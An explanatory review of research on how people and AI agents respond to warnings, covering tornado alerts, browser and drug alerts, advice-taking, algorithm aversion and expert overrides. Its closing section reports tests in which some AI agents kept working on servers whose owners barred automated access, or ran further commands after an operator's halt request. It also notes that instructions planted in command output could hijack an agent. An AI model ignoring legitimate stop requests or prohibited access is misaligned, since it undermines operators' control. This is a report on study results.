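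Lim and colleagues did not find the link in four surveys of residents of the south-eastern United States (4,162 participants in total). Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people reported acting. The reported figures imply that 10 extra percentage points of false alarms changed the odds of acting by between a 6% fall and a 15% rise, a range that excludes the 18% fall in the earlier survey. However, the ratio was a coarse measure, which tends to hide real effects. Counties averaged only about a dozen warnings over the five years used to calculate it, and around 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false.

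In both studies, people had little idea how often their local warnings were false. Almost two thirds of Trainor and colleagues' respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. Participants in the later surveys guessed on average that 39% were false, when the true figure was about 87%, and their guesses were uncorrelated with their own county's record. If false alarms do reduce sheltering, it is probably not because people consciously and accurately estimate how often warnings are correct, though they might still learn from experience without being able to state what they have learned.

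Part of the explanation is that people are not told when a warning was false. The National Weather Service records whether a tornado touched down in the warned area, but Trainor and colleagues note that it has no mechanism for informing the public. People also define "false alarm" differently. About 35% of respondents described it as a warning without good cause, while others thought a warning could be justified even if the tornado never formed. A resident who holds the second view may see many false alarms and find no reason to distrust the forecaster.

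Some people cannot do what a warning advises. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in southern Georgia on one day in January 2017. The survivors had followed the threat closely and tried to respond, but many had no safe place to go. Eleven people died in two manufactured-home parks, neither of which had a storm shelter. The first tornado came at night, 19 minutes after its warning. The second touched down the same minute forecasters issued the local warning, though they had already warned neighbouring counties. A count of who took shelter would make some of these people look complacent. Interviews with 23 survivors can't establish how common their situation is, but they show that a low response to a warning need not mean people distrust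 it.

A false-alarm ratio of 75% is a weak reason to ignore tornado warnings, though it matters more to people in strong houses than to people in mobile homes. If one in four warnings is true and the tornado damages 1% of the warned area, a particular home in that area has a one in 400 chance of being hit. If an unprotected person in a home that is hit has a 1% chance of dying, and would otherwise live another 40 years, ignoring the warning shortens their life by almost nine hours on average. Half an hour in a shelter is well worth it. In a sturdier house where the chance of dying is 0.1%, the average loss is about 53 minutes, and a long or difficult trip to a shelter might not be worth it.

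These findings may not apply to other hazards or countries. Pescaroli, Dryhurst and Karagiannis (2025), in *Bridging gaps in research and practice for early warning systems*, point out that most research on public warnings concerns particular places, hazards and events, and that international studies are scarce. Better records of behaviour would also help. Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues (2026) used location data from 580,000 mobile devices to study movement after evacuation alerts during the 2024 wildfires in Valparaíso, Chile. Such data don't depend on people remembering what they did, but researchers can't tell from a phone's movement whether its owner would have left without the alert.

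### Clicking past security and drug alerts

Software records every response to its warnings, so overrides are easy to count. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings of malicious software and phishing (sites that imitate others to steal passwords) and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past about a third of Firefox's warnings that a site's security certificate was faulty and 70% of Chrome's.

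Users of the same browser overrode one kind of warning far more often than another, so they had not simply stopped noticing warnings. Faulty certificates often result from a site owner's mistake rather than an attack, and a user who knows the site may be right to continue. Override rates also differed between browsers that warned of the same kind of fault, so the rate depends on more than the danger. The browsers differed in both their designs and their users. Rates were calculated per warning displayed, so someone who repeatedly visited one badly configured site could be counted many times.

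Habituation still plays a part. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply by the second time a person saw a warning and kept falling. Warnings that changed their appearance slowed this decline. Changing a warning's appearance doesn't make it more accurate, so this result fits habituation and would be hard to explain only as an inference about accuracy.

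Drug alerts appear when a doctor enters a prescription that the software flags as risky, for example because of an allergy or another medicine the patient is taking. Doctors can override most of these alerts, though some block the order. Someone has to review the patient's record to judge whether each override was appropriate, because a high override rate alone does not show that doctors are ignoring good advice.

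In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) examined medication alerts in American outpatient care. Doctors overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts (53%), and reviewers judged an average of 53% of the overrides appropriate. The matching percentages are a coincidence, since the first is a share of alerts and the second a share of overrides. Both figures varied widely between types of alert.

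| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Advice based on kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but reviewers judged nearly all the allergy overrides appropriate and most of the kidney overrides inappropriate. A hospital that tried to reduce all overrides would pressure doctors to obey allergy alerts they were right to reject. It would do better to send fewer unnecessary allergy alerts and find out why doctors were rejecting good advice about kidneys. The reviewers judged the quality of the decisions, so an inappropriate override did not necessarily harm the patient. A review of overrides also misses cases in which a doctor obeys a bad alert and withholds a useful drug.

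### When acting hides the answer

When acting on a warning prevents the harm, a true warning and a false alarm look the same afterwards. A doctor who changes a prescription because of an alert, for example, will usually never learn whether the original drug would have harmed the patient. Closing a port does not stop a storm, so a harbour master who acts on a storm warning can still see whether the storm came.

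Suppose a monitor raises 100 alarms in a year, each warning that a pump is about to burst, and 30 of them are true. Stopping the pump for service always prevents the burst, but the operator does not find out whether the pump would have failed. She can also make a quick check, which finds signs of trouble after 27 of the 30 true alarms and 33 of the 70 false ones. Stopping the pump costs a tenth as much as a burst. The table shows what she would learn under four policies, with costs given as multiples of the cost of one burst.

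| Policy | Alarms ignored | Bursts after those alarms | Precision she would infer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 0 | 0 | Cannot tell | 10 |
| Never stop | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30 |
| Stop only when her own check looks bad | 40 | 3 | 7.5% | 9 |
| Stop except on ten alarms chosen at random | 10 | About 3 | About 30%, roughly | About 12 |

The operator who always stops the pump does well, but she would see the same thing if the monitor broke and every alarm became false, so she would keep stopping the pump unnecessarily. The operator who never stops it learns the precision of the alarms, but only by allowing 30 bursts.

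The selective operator has the lowest cost and the most misleading evidence. Only 7.5% of the alarms she ignores are followed by a burst, which is below her 10% threshold, so she is right to ignore them. But if she took 7.5% to be the precision of all the alarms and began to ignore every one, her costs would rise from 9 to 30. The 7.5% leaves out the alarms she acted on, which were mostly the dangerous ones, because she never saw how they would have turned out if she had ignored them.

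Ignoring a few alarms at random gives a fair sample at an extra cost of about 2, compared with always stopping. Ten alarms are too few for a precise estimate, since anywhere from one to five bursts would be unsurprising. This experiment would be unacceptable if the danger could kill someone. The operator could instead have an engineer examine the parts she replaces, or compare total bursts before and after the monitor arrived. For example, the pump might have burst 33 times a year before and only 3 times a year now that she obeys every alarm. If nothing else changed, about 30 of the year's alarms were probably true.

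Sometimes a decision-maker can learn the truth only by acting. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious growth is cancer, but a doctor who decides against one may not find out for years. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know*, model a decision-maker who supervises a machine in this situation. She wants to make the best choice in each case but does not know whether the machine's recommendations are better than her own judgment. She can check the machine, and revise her opinion of it, only when she acts.

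In some conditions, the decision-maker never makes up her mind and keeps regularly overruling the machine without dismissing it completely. This happens because her own choices determine which of its recommendations she gets to check. She may also wrongly conclude that the machine is better. In the model, these errors do not require carelessness or a dislike of machines. Each decision can be sensible for the case at hand and still not produce the evidence she needs to judge the next recommendation. More experience does not necessarily help, because the new cases may be selected in the same way.

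### The price of fewer alarms

If false alarms weaken responses, one remedy is to send fewer warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes Spann, a local weather broadcaster in Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% of tornado warnings were false. He insisted that the high false-alarm ratio killed people in 2011. But we can't tell from his claim how many people would have died if forecasters had warned less often and missed more tornadoes.

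Brooks and Correia (2018) show in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* that the false-alarm ratio for US tornado warnings fell in 2012, apparently because the service was trying harder to avoid false alarms. But the share of tornadoes with a warning before touchdown also fell, from 70% in 2011 to about 50% in 2013–2016. When a warning came in advance, the average notice was 15.6 minutes in 2012–2016, compared with 18.8 minutes over the previous 26 years. Changes in tornado strength explained less than a tenth of the drop in advance warnings. Brooks and Correia interpret such a pattern as a change in the threshold for issuing a warning, which trades false alarms against misses without improving the forecasts.

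The additional misses were mostly weak tornadoes. Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, found that between 1998 and 2017 forecasters warned of 67% of tornadoes in the weakest of six damage categories and all 19 in the strongest, counting warnings issued while the tornado was already on the ground. Missing a weak tornado does less harm than missing a strong one, so a simple count of misses exaggerates the harm.

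The port example illustrates when fewer alarms are better. Suppose the warning service adopted a stricter rule that, over 10,000 days, caught 120 storms instead of 180 and gave 98 false alarms instead of 490. Its precision would rise from 27% to 55%. The table shows how much a port saves, compared with never closing, if it obeys every warning. The last column shows how often a port must obey warnings under the original rule for that rule to remain the better choice, assuming the port would always obey the stricter one.

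| Port's action threshold | Saving, original rule | Saving, stricter rule | Compliance the original rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 173 | 118 | 68% |
| 10% | 113 | 98 | 87% |
| 20% | 46 | 76 | Worse even at 100% |

Fewer alarms are better for the port with the 20% threshold even if false alarms don't affect its trust, but they are better for the port with the 1% threshold only if frequent warnings would cause it to ignore almost a third of them. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) includes this effect in a cost-loss model by making compliance depend on false alarms. A warner who sends fewer warnings for this reason needs evidence of how much compliance would improve, and the tornado surveys disagree about whether it would improve at all. Simmons and Sutter's own results offer little support for simply cutting warnings. They estimated that false alarms and lead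 times affected casualties by similar amounts, and concluded that the service could not save lives just by accepting more of one error to reduce the other.

More precise warnings avoid that trade-off because they spare people who are a safe distance from the storm while still warning those in its path. Until October 2007, the National Weather Service issued tornado warnings for whole counties, though most of the warned area was a safe distance from the storm. It then began warning only the threatened area around each storm. In *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Sutter and Erickson (2010) calculated that Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under county warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion a year. They expected the change to shrink the warned area by 70% to 75%, and Cho and Kurdzo later measured a reduction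 of about 60%. The false-alarm ratio doesn't reflect most of this benefit because it counts warnings regardless of how many people each one reaches.

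## How much weight people give to advice from people and algorithms

Better warnings help a port only if its harbour master is willing to change her mind. Psychologists measure that willingness by the weight on advice, the share of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a harbour master expects a storm to do £100,000 of damage, an adviser estimates £140,000, and she settles on £112,000. She has moved £12,000 of the £40,000 between the two estimates, so her weight on the advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the adviser, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted his figure.

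Researchers measure the weight people give to advice with the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, called the judge, estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities. She then sees someone else's estimate and may revise her own, and she is sometimes rewarded for accuracy. Her first estimate shows what she thought before she saw the advice.

A decision-maker can give a warning some weight and still not act on it. Suppose the harbour master puts the chance of a storm at 5%, the weather office puts it at 20%, and she closes the port if her estimate reaches 10%. If she gives the office's forecast a weight of 0.3, her estimate rises to 9.5% and the port stays open. She would close it at a weight of 0.39, which raises her estimate to 10.9%.

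### How much people move, and how much they should

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results from 129 samples with 17,296 participants in total. The average weight was 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. Individual results varied far more widely than that interval, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 after allowing for sampling error. Students in one German study of distances gave advice a weight of 0.16, while participants in a study about buying a car gave it 0.71. The true average may be lower than 0.39, because studies with low weights appeared to be missing from the literature in a statistical test. Experimenters also usually count a move away from the advice as zero, which pushes the average up.

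Researchers often call this underuse, because they take 0.5 as the rational weight. That benchmark is correct if the judge and the adviser are equally accurate and make independent errors, since averaging then cancels the most error. More generally, if *σ*₁ is the typical size of the judge's error and *σ*₂ that of the adviser's, and neither leans systematically high or low, the best weight is

*σ*₁² / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²).

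Advice should get a weight of 0.8 when the adviser's typical error is half the judge's, and 0.2 when it is twice the judge's. A weight of 0.39 can therefore be too low or too high, depending on how accurate the adviser is relative to the judge.

Underusing advice also adds little error when the judge and adviser are equally accurate. A weight of 0.5 would halve the judge's expected squared error, and a weight of 0.39 reduces it by 48%. But if the adviser's typical error is half the judge's, the best weight reduces the judge's expected squared error by 80%, and a weight of 0.39 reduces it by only 59%. Underusing advice therefore adds the most error when the adviser is much better informed, as a weather office with instruments usually is.

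The average also combines different responses to advice. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies and distinguished three responses: declining the advice, adopting it outright and compromising. Compromise was the most common overall, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. Full adoption was fairly rare.

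Someone who ignores an equally good adviser 61 times out of 100 and copies the adviser's estimate the other 39 times gives the advice an average weight of 0.39. She never averages the two estimates, so the advice doesn't make her more accurate unless she can tell which estimate is better in each case.

### Why people hold on to their first estimate

People may underuse advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which a first number pulls later estimates towards it, whatever its source. People may also overestimate their own accuracy.

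Bailey and colleagues cite studies in which people took more advice when they said they knew little or when the task was difficult. This fits both the explanation based on reasons and the one based on overconfidence, since people who know little have fewer reasons for their own estimates and are less sure of them. The explanations are hard to separate in the standard experiment, because a judge who makes a first estimate has both her own reasons for it and some confidence in it.

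A researcher could distinguish between these explanations for why people discount advice by changing one factor at a time. If anchoring is responsible, people should stay close to a starting number even when someone else gave it to them. If people discount advice because they don't know the adviser's reasons, hearing those reasons should make them give it more weight. If overconfidence is responsible, feedback on past errors should increase the weight given to advice more among overconfident people than among others.

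In the meta-analysis, information about the adviser was the strongest predictor of how much weight people gave to advice. Participants gave a weight of 0.48 to advisers whose description suggested high quality, 0.37 to those described neutrally and 0.32 to those whose description suggested low quality. Bailey and colleagues suggest that people treat an unknown adviser almost like a poor one because they worry more about the risk of bad advice than they value the benefit of good advice. When people knew nothing about the adviser's quality, they gave a weight of 0.55 on subjective or uncertain questions, such as forecasts of share prices, and 0.35 on questions with one correct answer. The researchers found no effect of age, gender or national culture, though few samples included children or people over 65.

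The conditions in these experiments differ from those of most warnings. In nearly all of them, people received advice they had not asked for, usually through a computer and from an anonymous adviser. Participants also answered with a number, so they could compromise between their own estimate and the advice, whereas a harbour master often has to choose between closing the port and leaving it open.

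### A recommendation or a probability?

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) studied those choices in an experiment that compared a plain recommendation with a stated probability. In their main study, 240 students at an American university each played 100 rounds of a cost-loss game, choosing each time whether to pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. Protection cost 75 tokens for half the students and 25 for the others, so their action thresholds were 75% and 25%. The chance of a loss changed from round to round, and everyone knew that it averaged 50%.

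Some students got no other information. Others saw the exact chance for that round, a recommendation to "take the risk" or "take the cost", or both. Bolton and Katok told the students who got recommendations that following them was optional but would earn the most money on average. After every round, all the students saw whether the loss had occurred, even if they had paid for protection, so those who acted on a forecast could still see whether it had been right.

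A student who knows only the 50% average should usually take the risk if protection costs 75 and pay for protection if it costs 25. A forecast can support that choice or give a reason to depart from it. The table shows how often students took the better action.

| Cost of protection | Better action this round | No forecast | Recommendation only | Probability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
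| 75 | Take the risk (usual) | 77% | 86% | 81% | 83% |
| 75 | Pay for protection (exception) | 22% | 62% | 88% | 82% |
| 25 | Pay for protection (usual) | 70% | 87% | 78% | 83% |
| 25 | Take the risk (exception) | 28% | 68% | 94% | 91% |

Recommendations worked better than probabilities when they confirmed the usual action, but probabilities worked much better when the forecast justified an exception, whether that meant buying protection or taking the risk. Students who rarely needed protection followed only 62% of recommendations to buy it, but bought it 88% of the time when the stated probability made it worthwhile. Most public warnings resemble this case, since heeding them means interrupting a normal routine.

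Ignoring those recommendations was a small mistake. If the chances of a loss were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, they averaged 87.5% when the recommendation was to pay 75 tokens for protection. Taking the risk anyway cost an extra 12.5 tokens on average, or just over one cent. Risk aversion can't explain the pattern, because a risk-averse student would have been especially keen to follow advice to buy protection.

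Bolton and Katok attribute much of the difference to wrong forecasts, which include both false alarms and losses after advice to take the risk. By their estimates, each additional wrong forecast reduced the odds of following a later call for an exception to the usual action by about 9% when students saw only recommendations, and by about 5% when they saw the probability. Students who see a probability of 80% can expect no loss one time in five, but the recommendation "take the cost" doesn't prepare them for that. Wrong forecasts didn't reduce compliance with later forecasts that confirmed the usual action. A student who stops trusting the forecasts would take that action anyway.

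A second study tested whether an explanation could replace the probability. In the game with expensive protection, some of the 118 students also read that the recommendation was based on comparing the cost of protection with the expected loss. This explanation slightly reduced the damage from wrong forecasts but didn't significantly increase correct choices. Showing the probability made students more likely to buy protection when they should, but also somewhat more likely to buy it when they shouldn't.

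Everyone in a given game faced the same costs, so one recommendation suited them all. Outside the laboratory, a probability may have a further advantage that this experiment couldn't measure, because ports with different thresholds can use the same probability even though they may need different recommendations. For a principal who struggles with numbers, giving both a probability and a recommendation is a reasonable compromise.

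### When people prefer an algorithm

A growing share of warnings comes from software, and people don't always treat software like a human adviser. "Algorithm aversion" is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it is demonstrably better than human judgement. "Algorithm appreciation" is a greater willingness to follow the same advice when it comes from an algorithm. The two terms come from research whose findings seemed to conflict. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) recounts that an influential 2015 paper found that people forgave AI errors less readily than human ones, and a 2019 paper found that they preferred advice from an AI.

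Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to find out when people prefer AI to humans. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans at the task and that the task didn't require attention to someone's individual circumstances. When either condition failed, they preferred humans. Fraud detection usually meets both conditions, but medical diagnosis often fails the second because patients want a doctor who sees how they differ from other people.

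Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Elsewhere, they preferred humans by an average of 0.50. If one group rated an AI adviser and another group rated a human one, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 58% of the time in the first case and about 36% of the time in the second. So even where people typically prefer humans, many like the AI at least as well.

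Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a similar overall pattern in 440 results from consumer research. On average, people were mildly averse to AI, by 0.21 standard deviations, but they think this resistance depends strongly on context, changes quickly and often results from how researchers study it. Qin and colleagues also found that appreciation was stronger in what people said than in what they did. A survey in which people praise an AI monitor is therefore weak evidence that they will act on its warnings.

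Other reviews suggest further causes of algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) mentions a desire for perfect predictions, a low tolerance for an algorithm's mistakes, and tasks that seem subjective or emotional. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), aversion is often stronger among experts in a field. Experts may be right to give an algorithm less weight than novices do, because their own estimates are better, but they make an error if they give it less weight than its accuracy relative to theirs justifies.

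The same test applies to someone who abandons an algorithm after seeing it fail. The failure may be a good reason to trust the algorithm less, just as a false alarm can be a good reason to trust a human warner less. But she will do worse if she switches to a human who fails more often.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, measured how much people lose by delegating too little to AI. Participants did prediction tasks, such as detecting deceptive hotel reviews, and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. In one version, they had full information about every system's quality. They avoided the poor systems, but handed only about 58% of predictions to systems that they could see were right 90% of the time. On average, this cost them around 20% of what they would have earned by delegating everything.

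When participants knew nothing about individual systems, they used AI too little if few of the systems were poor and too much if many were. Showing them each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, improved their choice of system without changing how often they delegated. Information that helps a principal pick the right warner may therefore do little to make her heed warnings more often.

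### Warnings about the adviser itself

An algorithm can be reliable on familiar cases but unreliable on cases unlike those in its training data, so people should adjust its advice more in the unfamiliar cases. *Warnings and Endorsements* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) found that people adjust by too similar an amount in both. For example, if an algorithm underestimates damage by £2,000 for ordinary storms and £20,000 for unusual ones, someone who always adds £10,000 will overestimate the ordinary damage by £8,000 and underestimate the unusual damage by £10,000.

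In an online experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, participants who faced a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those who faced only one kind. The researchers then tested a warning that a case lay outside the algorithm's usual range and an endorsement saying that it lay inside. The warning reduced the average distance from the best prediction by 35%, the endorsement by 28% and the two together by 49%. In a further experiment, the messages still worked when cases lay only slightly outside the training range.

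An endorsement shows people when they can use the algorithm's advice with little adjustment. Without one, a person who distrusts the algorithm because of its errors in unusual cases may also adjust its good predictions and make them worse. But someone has to know which cases are unusual. A computer can compare a storm's wind speed with those in its records, but it may have no data on a breakwater built in the harbour since then.

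### Where to look, or what to do

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish an attention signal, a warning that only draws attention to a decision, from an action signal, which names the action to take. They compared the two in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. Depending on the game, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments, only marked those moments as important, or gave no help.

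INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* reports that action signals and attention signals both led to better play than no help. Action signals improved the immediate move more, but when players then had to continue alone, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Attention signals made players slow down and think, and their later moves improved too. For expert players, attention signals brought more than 70% of the benefit of action signals, while weaker players gained less from them.

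A player who copies a strong move may not understand the position it creates, and a ship's master who moves to a recommended anchorage may not know what to do when the wind shifts, unless the next instruction arrives in time. An action signal is therefore safer when one step ends the danger, as when a pilot must turn at once to avoid a collision. An attention signal suits a danger that requires several decisions, when the person responsible has the skill and time to make them.

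The chess AI's advice was extremely accurate, so copying it did no immediate harm. A principal who copied a less reliable warner would also copy its errors. But an attention signal does little to protect a principal with poor judgement from her own errors.

### Disagreeing with an AI

Experts often have an opinion before they see the AI's recommendation. In *Attribution and Persuasion*, Li, Li and colleagues distinguish two sources of disagreement. In an attention difference, the AI has noticed something the expert missed, such as a clause in a contract. In a comprehension difference, both have seen the same facts but interpret them differently. An expert can accept that she overlooked a clause without doubting her legal judgement, but to give way on what the clause means, she has to accept that the AI's judgement is better.

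Li and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that an AI can be more persuasive when it does not give its reasons. In the model, a doctor examines two regions of a scan, only one of which shows whether the patient is ill. The doctor and the AI can each overlook an abnormality or be wrong about which region matters.

Suppose the left and right regions are each abnormal in 40% of patients, but only one of them is relevant to the diagnosis. The doctor notices 70% of abnormalities and correctly identifies the relevant region 80% of the time. The AI notices 90% and correctly identifies the relevant region 75% of the time. The doctor sees an abnormality only on the left but believes that the right side is relevant. Based on what she has seen, the chance of illness is 33%, so she decides that the patient is healthy. The AI then says the patient is ill.

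| What the doctor learns from the AI | How often, given its disagreement | Chance of illness | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | Always | 64% | Ill |
| Reasons: it also saw an abnormality on the right | 35% | 100% | Ill |
| Reasons: it saw only the left one but thinks the left matters | 65% | 44% | Healthy |

When the AI gives no reasons, the doctor changes her mind because she might have missed something, but she keeps her own view once she can see that the AI is interpreting the same abnormality differently.

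More persuasion does not lead to better decisions here. The doctor is right 64% of the time if she sees only the recommendation and about 71% of the time if she also sees the reasons. A rational doctor who cares only about the patient can't do worse by learning more before she decides, so hiding the reasons must help in some other way.

Career concerns may lead less skilled doctors to reject good advice from an AI. Skilled doctors have good reason to trust their own interpretation, so deferring to the AI can look like a lack of skill. If the AI doesn't give its reasons, even skilled doctors will sometimes follow it, so deferring no longer makes a doctor look less skilled. Li and colleagues show that this can improve decisions overall. Letting doctors consult the AI privately can also help, because nobody then sees whether they deferred.

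Hiding the AI's reasons can also lead a doctor to investigate more. Another test is worth more to her when she disagrees with the AI's conclusion and can't see its evidence, which might have convinced her that the recommendation was sensible and that she could stop there.

These results come from a model of rational doctors, so they don't show how often black-box advice helps in hospitals. Li and colleagues cite evidence that real professionals are less open to correction than the doctors in the model. Lebovitz and colleagues reported in 2022 that doctors tended to explain away disagreements with an AI. Liu and colleagues found in 2026 that drivers were less likely to follow an AI's recommendations when they contradicted the drivers' past experience or what their peers did.

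### When professionals override an algorithm

An override can improve on an algorithm if the professional has information the algorithm lacks. INFORMS's *The Indispensable Human in the Age of AI* gives the example of a fashion manager who sees a trend on social media that the company's forecasting software can't detect. An override can also help when conditions have changed since the software was trained. But people with such information may not use it well. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Balakrishnan and colleagues that decision-makers with private information weigh AI advice naively.

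Medical studies suggest that expertise alone doesn't determine how well people combine AI advice with their own judgement. Erlei and colleagues describe work by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists with AI assistance made better decisions when the AI's signal was certain, but failed to update their beliefs when it was uncertain. By contrast, Reverberi and colleagues found that endoscopists, who examine patients internally with a camera, combined the two rationally.

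The students who did well with stated probabilities had a simpler task than the radiologists, who had difficulty with uncertain signals. The students had no evidence of their own about each round, so they only had to compare a number with a threshold, while a radiologist has to combine the AI's number with her own reading of the scan.

Combining two estimates can be hard even when they agree. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and the radiologist's reading and the AI's reading each imply, on their own, a 40% chance that this patient has it. If the two readings rest on independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives a combined chance of 80%. If both rest on the same shadow, interpreted in the same way, the chance is still 40%. Averaging the two estimates gives 40% in both cases. The weight on advice can't describe what the radiologist should do here, because the distance from her first estimate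 to the advice is zero.

A similar problem arises with pretrial risk scores, which estimate the chance that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. A judge who departs from the recommendation may have noticed something relevant in the courtroom, or may be reacting to something irrelevant. As with drug alerts, her override rate doesn't show which is true. Researchers can use outcomes to tell, but only for the defendants she releases.

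A hypothetical example shows how researchers can get around this problem. Two judges each receive 1,000 randomly assigned cases. For each judge, the score leads to 800 recommendations for release and 200 for detention. The first judge releases 60 of the 200 defendants recommended for detention and detains 80 of the 800 recommended for release, so she overrides 14% of the recommendations. The court considers detention justified only if the chance of a missed hearing or a new arrest is above 30%.

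Of the 60 defendants she releases against advice, 15 (25%) miss court or are arrested again, so these overrides are sensible on average. The 80 she detains against advice have no chance to do either. The second judge releases all 800 of his defendants who were recommended for release, and 88 of them miss court or are arrested. The first judge releases 720 of her 800, and 72 of them do. Because the court assigns cases at random, the two groups of 800 should be similar. The difference of 16 suggests that about 20% of the 80 would have missed court or been arrested if released, which is below the court's threshold.

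The first judge's lenient overrides therefore improved on the score, but her harsh ones made decisions worse. Banning all overrides would lose the benefit of the lenient ones, and praising her independence would encourage the harsh ones. With real cases, chance could easily produce differences larger than 16 between the groups, so researchers would need many more defendants to draw conclusions about either judge.

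## AI agents as recipients of warnings

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by running commands on a server or following links on a website. Like a harbour master, it can be a principal, because it can carry on or change course when a warning reaches it, unless the software blocks it from continuing. Uptake means the same for an agent as for a person, but it is easier to measure because a researcher can run the same agent through the same task many times, with and without the warning. Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work, which is useful but incomplete evidence of what they noticed.

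An AI agent can mishandle a warning in several ways, which need different remedies. For example, an agent that schedules a port's tugs might download weather data containing a storm warning. It may overlook the warning, or notice it but wrongly judge it irrelevant. It may correctly judge that the tugs would be in danger and send them out anyway. Or it may keep them in port because of a false warning that it could have checked. Making warnings more prominent would help an agent that overlooks them, but would make things worse for an agent that believes false ones.

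### Information that agents see and ignore

Some of the clearest evidence on attention comes from an experiment that did not test warnings. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) left the complete solution to each task where agents were likely to come across it. On command-line tasks, three models came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or used it in 37% to 50%. In over 90% of runs on everyday tasks in simulated phone and email apps, the models saw documentation for a command that returned the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%.

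A second language model then read what the agents wrote after they saw a solution but didn't use it. On the command-line tasks, one model, gpt-oss-120b, did not mention the solution in 50% of these cases. In another 45% it mentioned the solution but made no plan to look at it, and in 5% it stated a preference for its own approach. In under 1% it planned to look but didn't. On a set of software repairs, it did not mention the solution in 97% of cases. Neither of the two models examined this way ever gave suspicion of a trap as a reason for ignoring a solution, though that could be a good reason to do so.

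The agents could use the information when something drew their attention to it. When Engländer and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b, just as it discovered a solution, whether anything it had observed might be relevant, it used the solutions in 53% of runs, up from 37%. Use also rose with more reasoning, from 11% at the lowest setting to 37% at the highest. Agents may be better or worse at noticing warnings than these figures suggest, because a solution helps an agent finish its task, while a warning usually gives it a reason to stop.

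### Notices that ask an agent to stop

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether AI agents would withdraw from a server when a message asked them to, although their access still worked. The agents had the harmless task of checking how much disk space was free. In the main test of access, a notice on connection said that the server's owner prohibited automated access and that any AI agent should disconnect and report the notice. In a separate test, agents were partway through a longer health check when a message told them to halt at the operator's request. The table gives the results for models released in 2024 and 2025, which newer models have since overtaken.

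| Model | Withdrew when the notice barred access | Stopped when told to halt mid-task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of 3 | Not tested |

In 17 of its 20 attempts at the task, Llama produced garbled output and never registered the notice. Without a notice, the five models completed the disk check in 98 of 100 trials, so the withdrawals were a response to the notice. The model that withdrew most reliably at the start never stopped mid-task. Gemini, the least reliable of the four main models at the start, was the only one that stopped mid-task. An operator who has tested an agent's response to one kind of notice therefore can't assume it will respond the same way to another.

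The halt test also showed that agents can notice a halt message without obeying it. For the two OpenAI models, Munirathinam put the message either in the output of a command or in the conversation itself, where it was more prominent. The models mentioned it in none of the 20 trials when it came in command output, and in all 20 when it came in the conversation. They didn't stop in either case, and ran about two and a half more commands on average.

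Whether the two models should have stopped depends on who sent the message. According to the notice, the operator had requested the stop, and stopping a routine health check does little harm. But outsiders can sometimes write text that ends up in an agent's command output, so an agent that obeyed every instruction it found there would be easy to hijack. Continuing was harder to justify when the instruction to halt came through the conversation, where an agent's legitimate instructions normally arrive.

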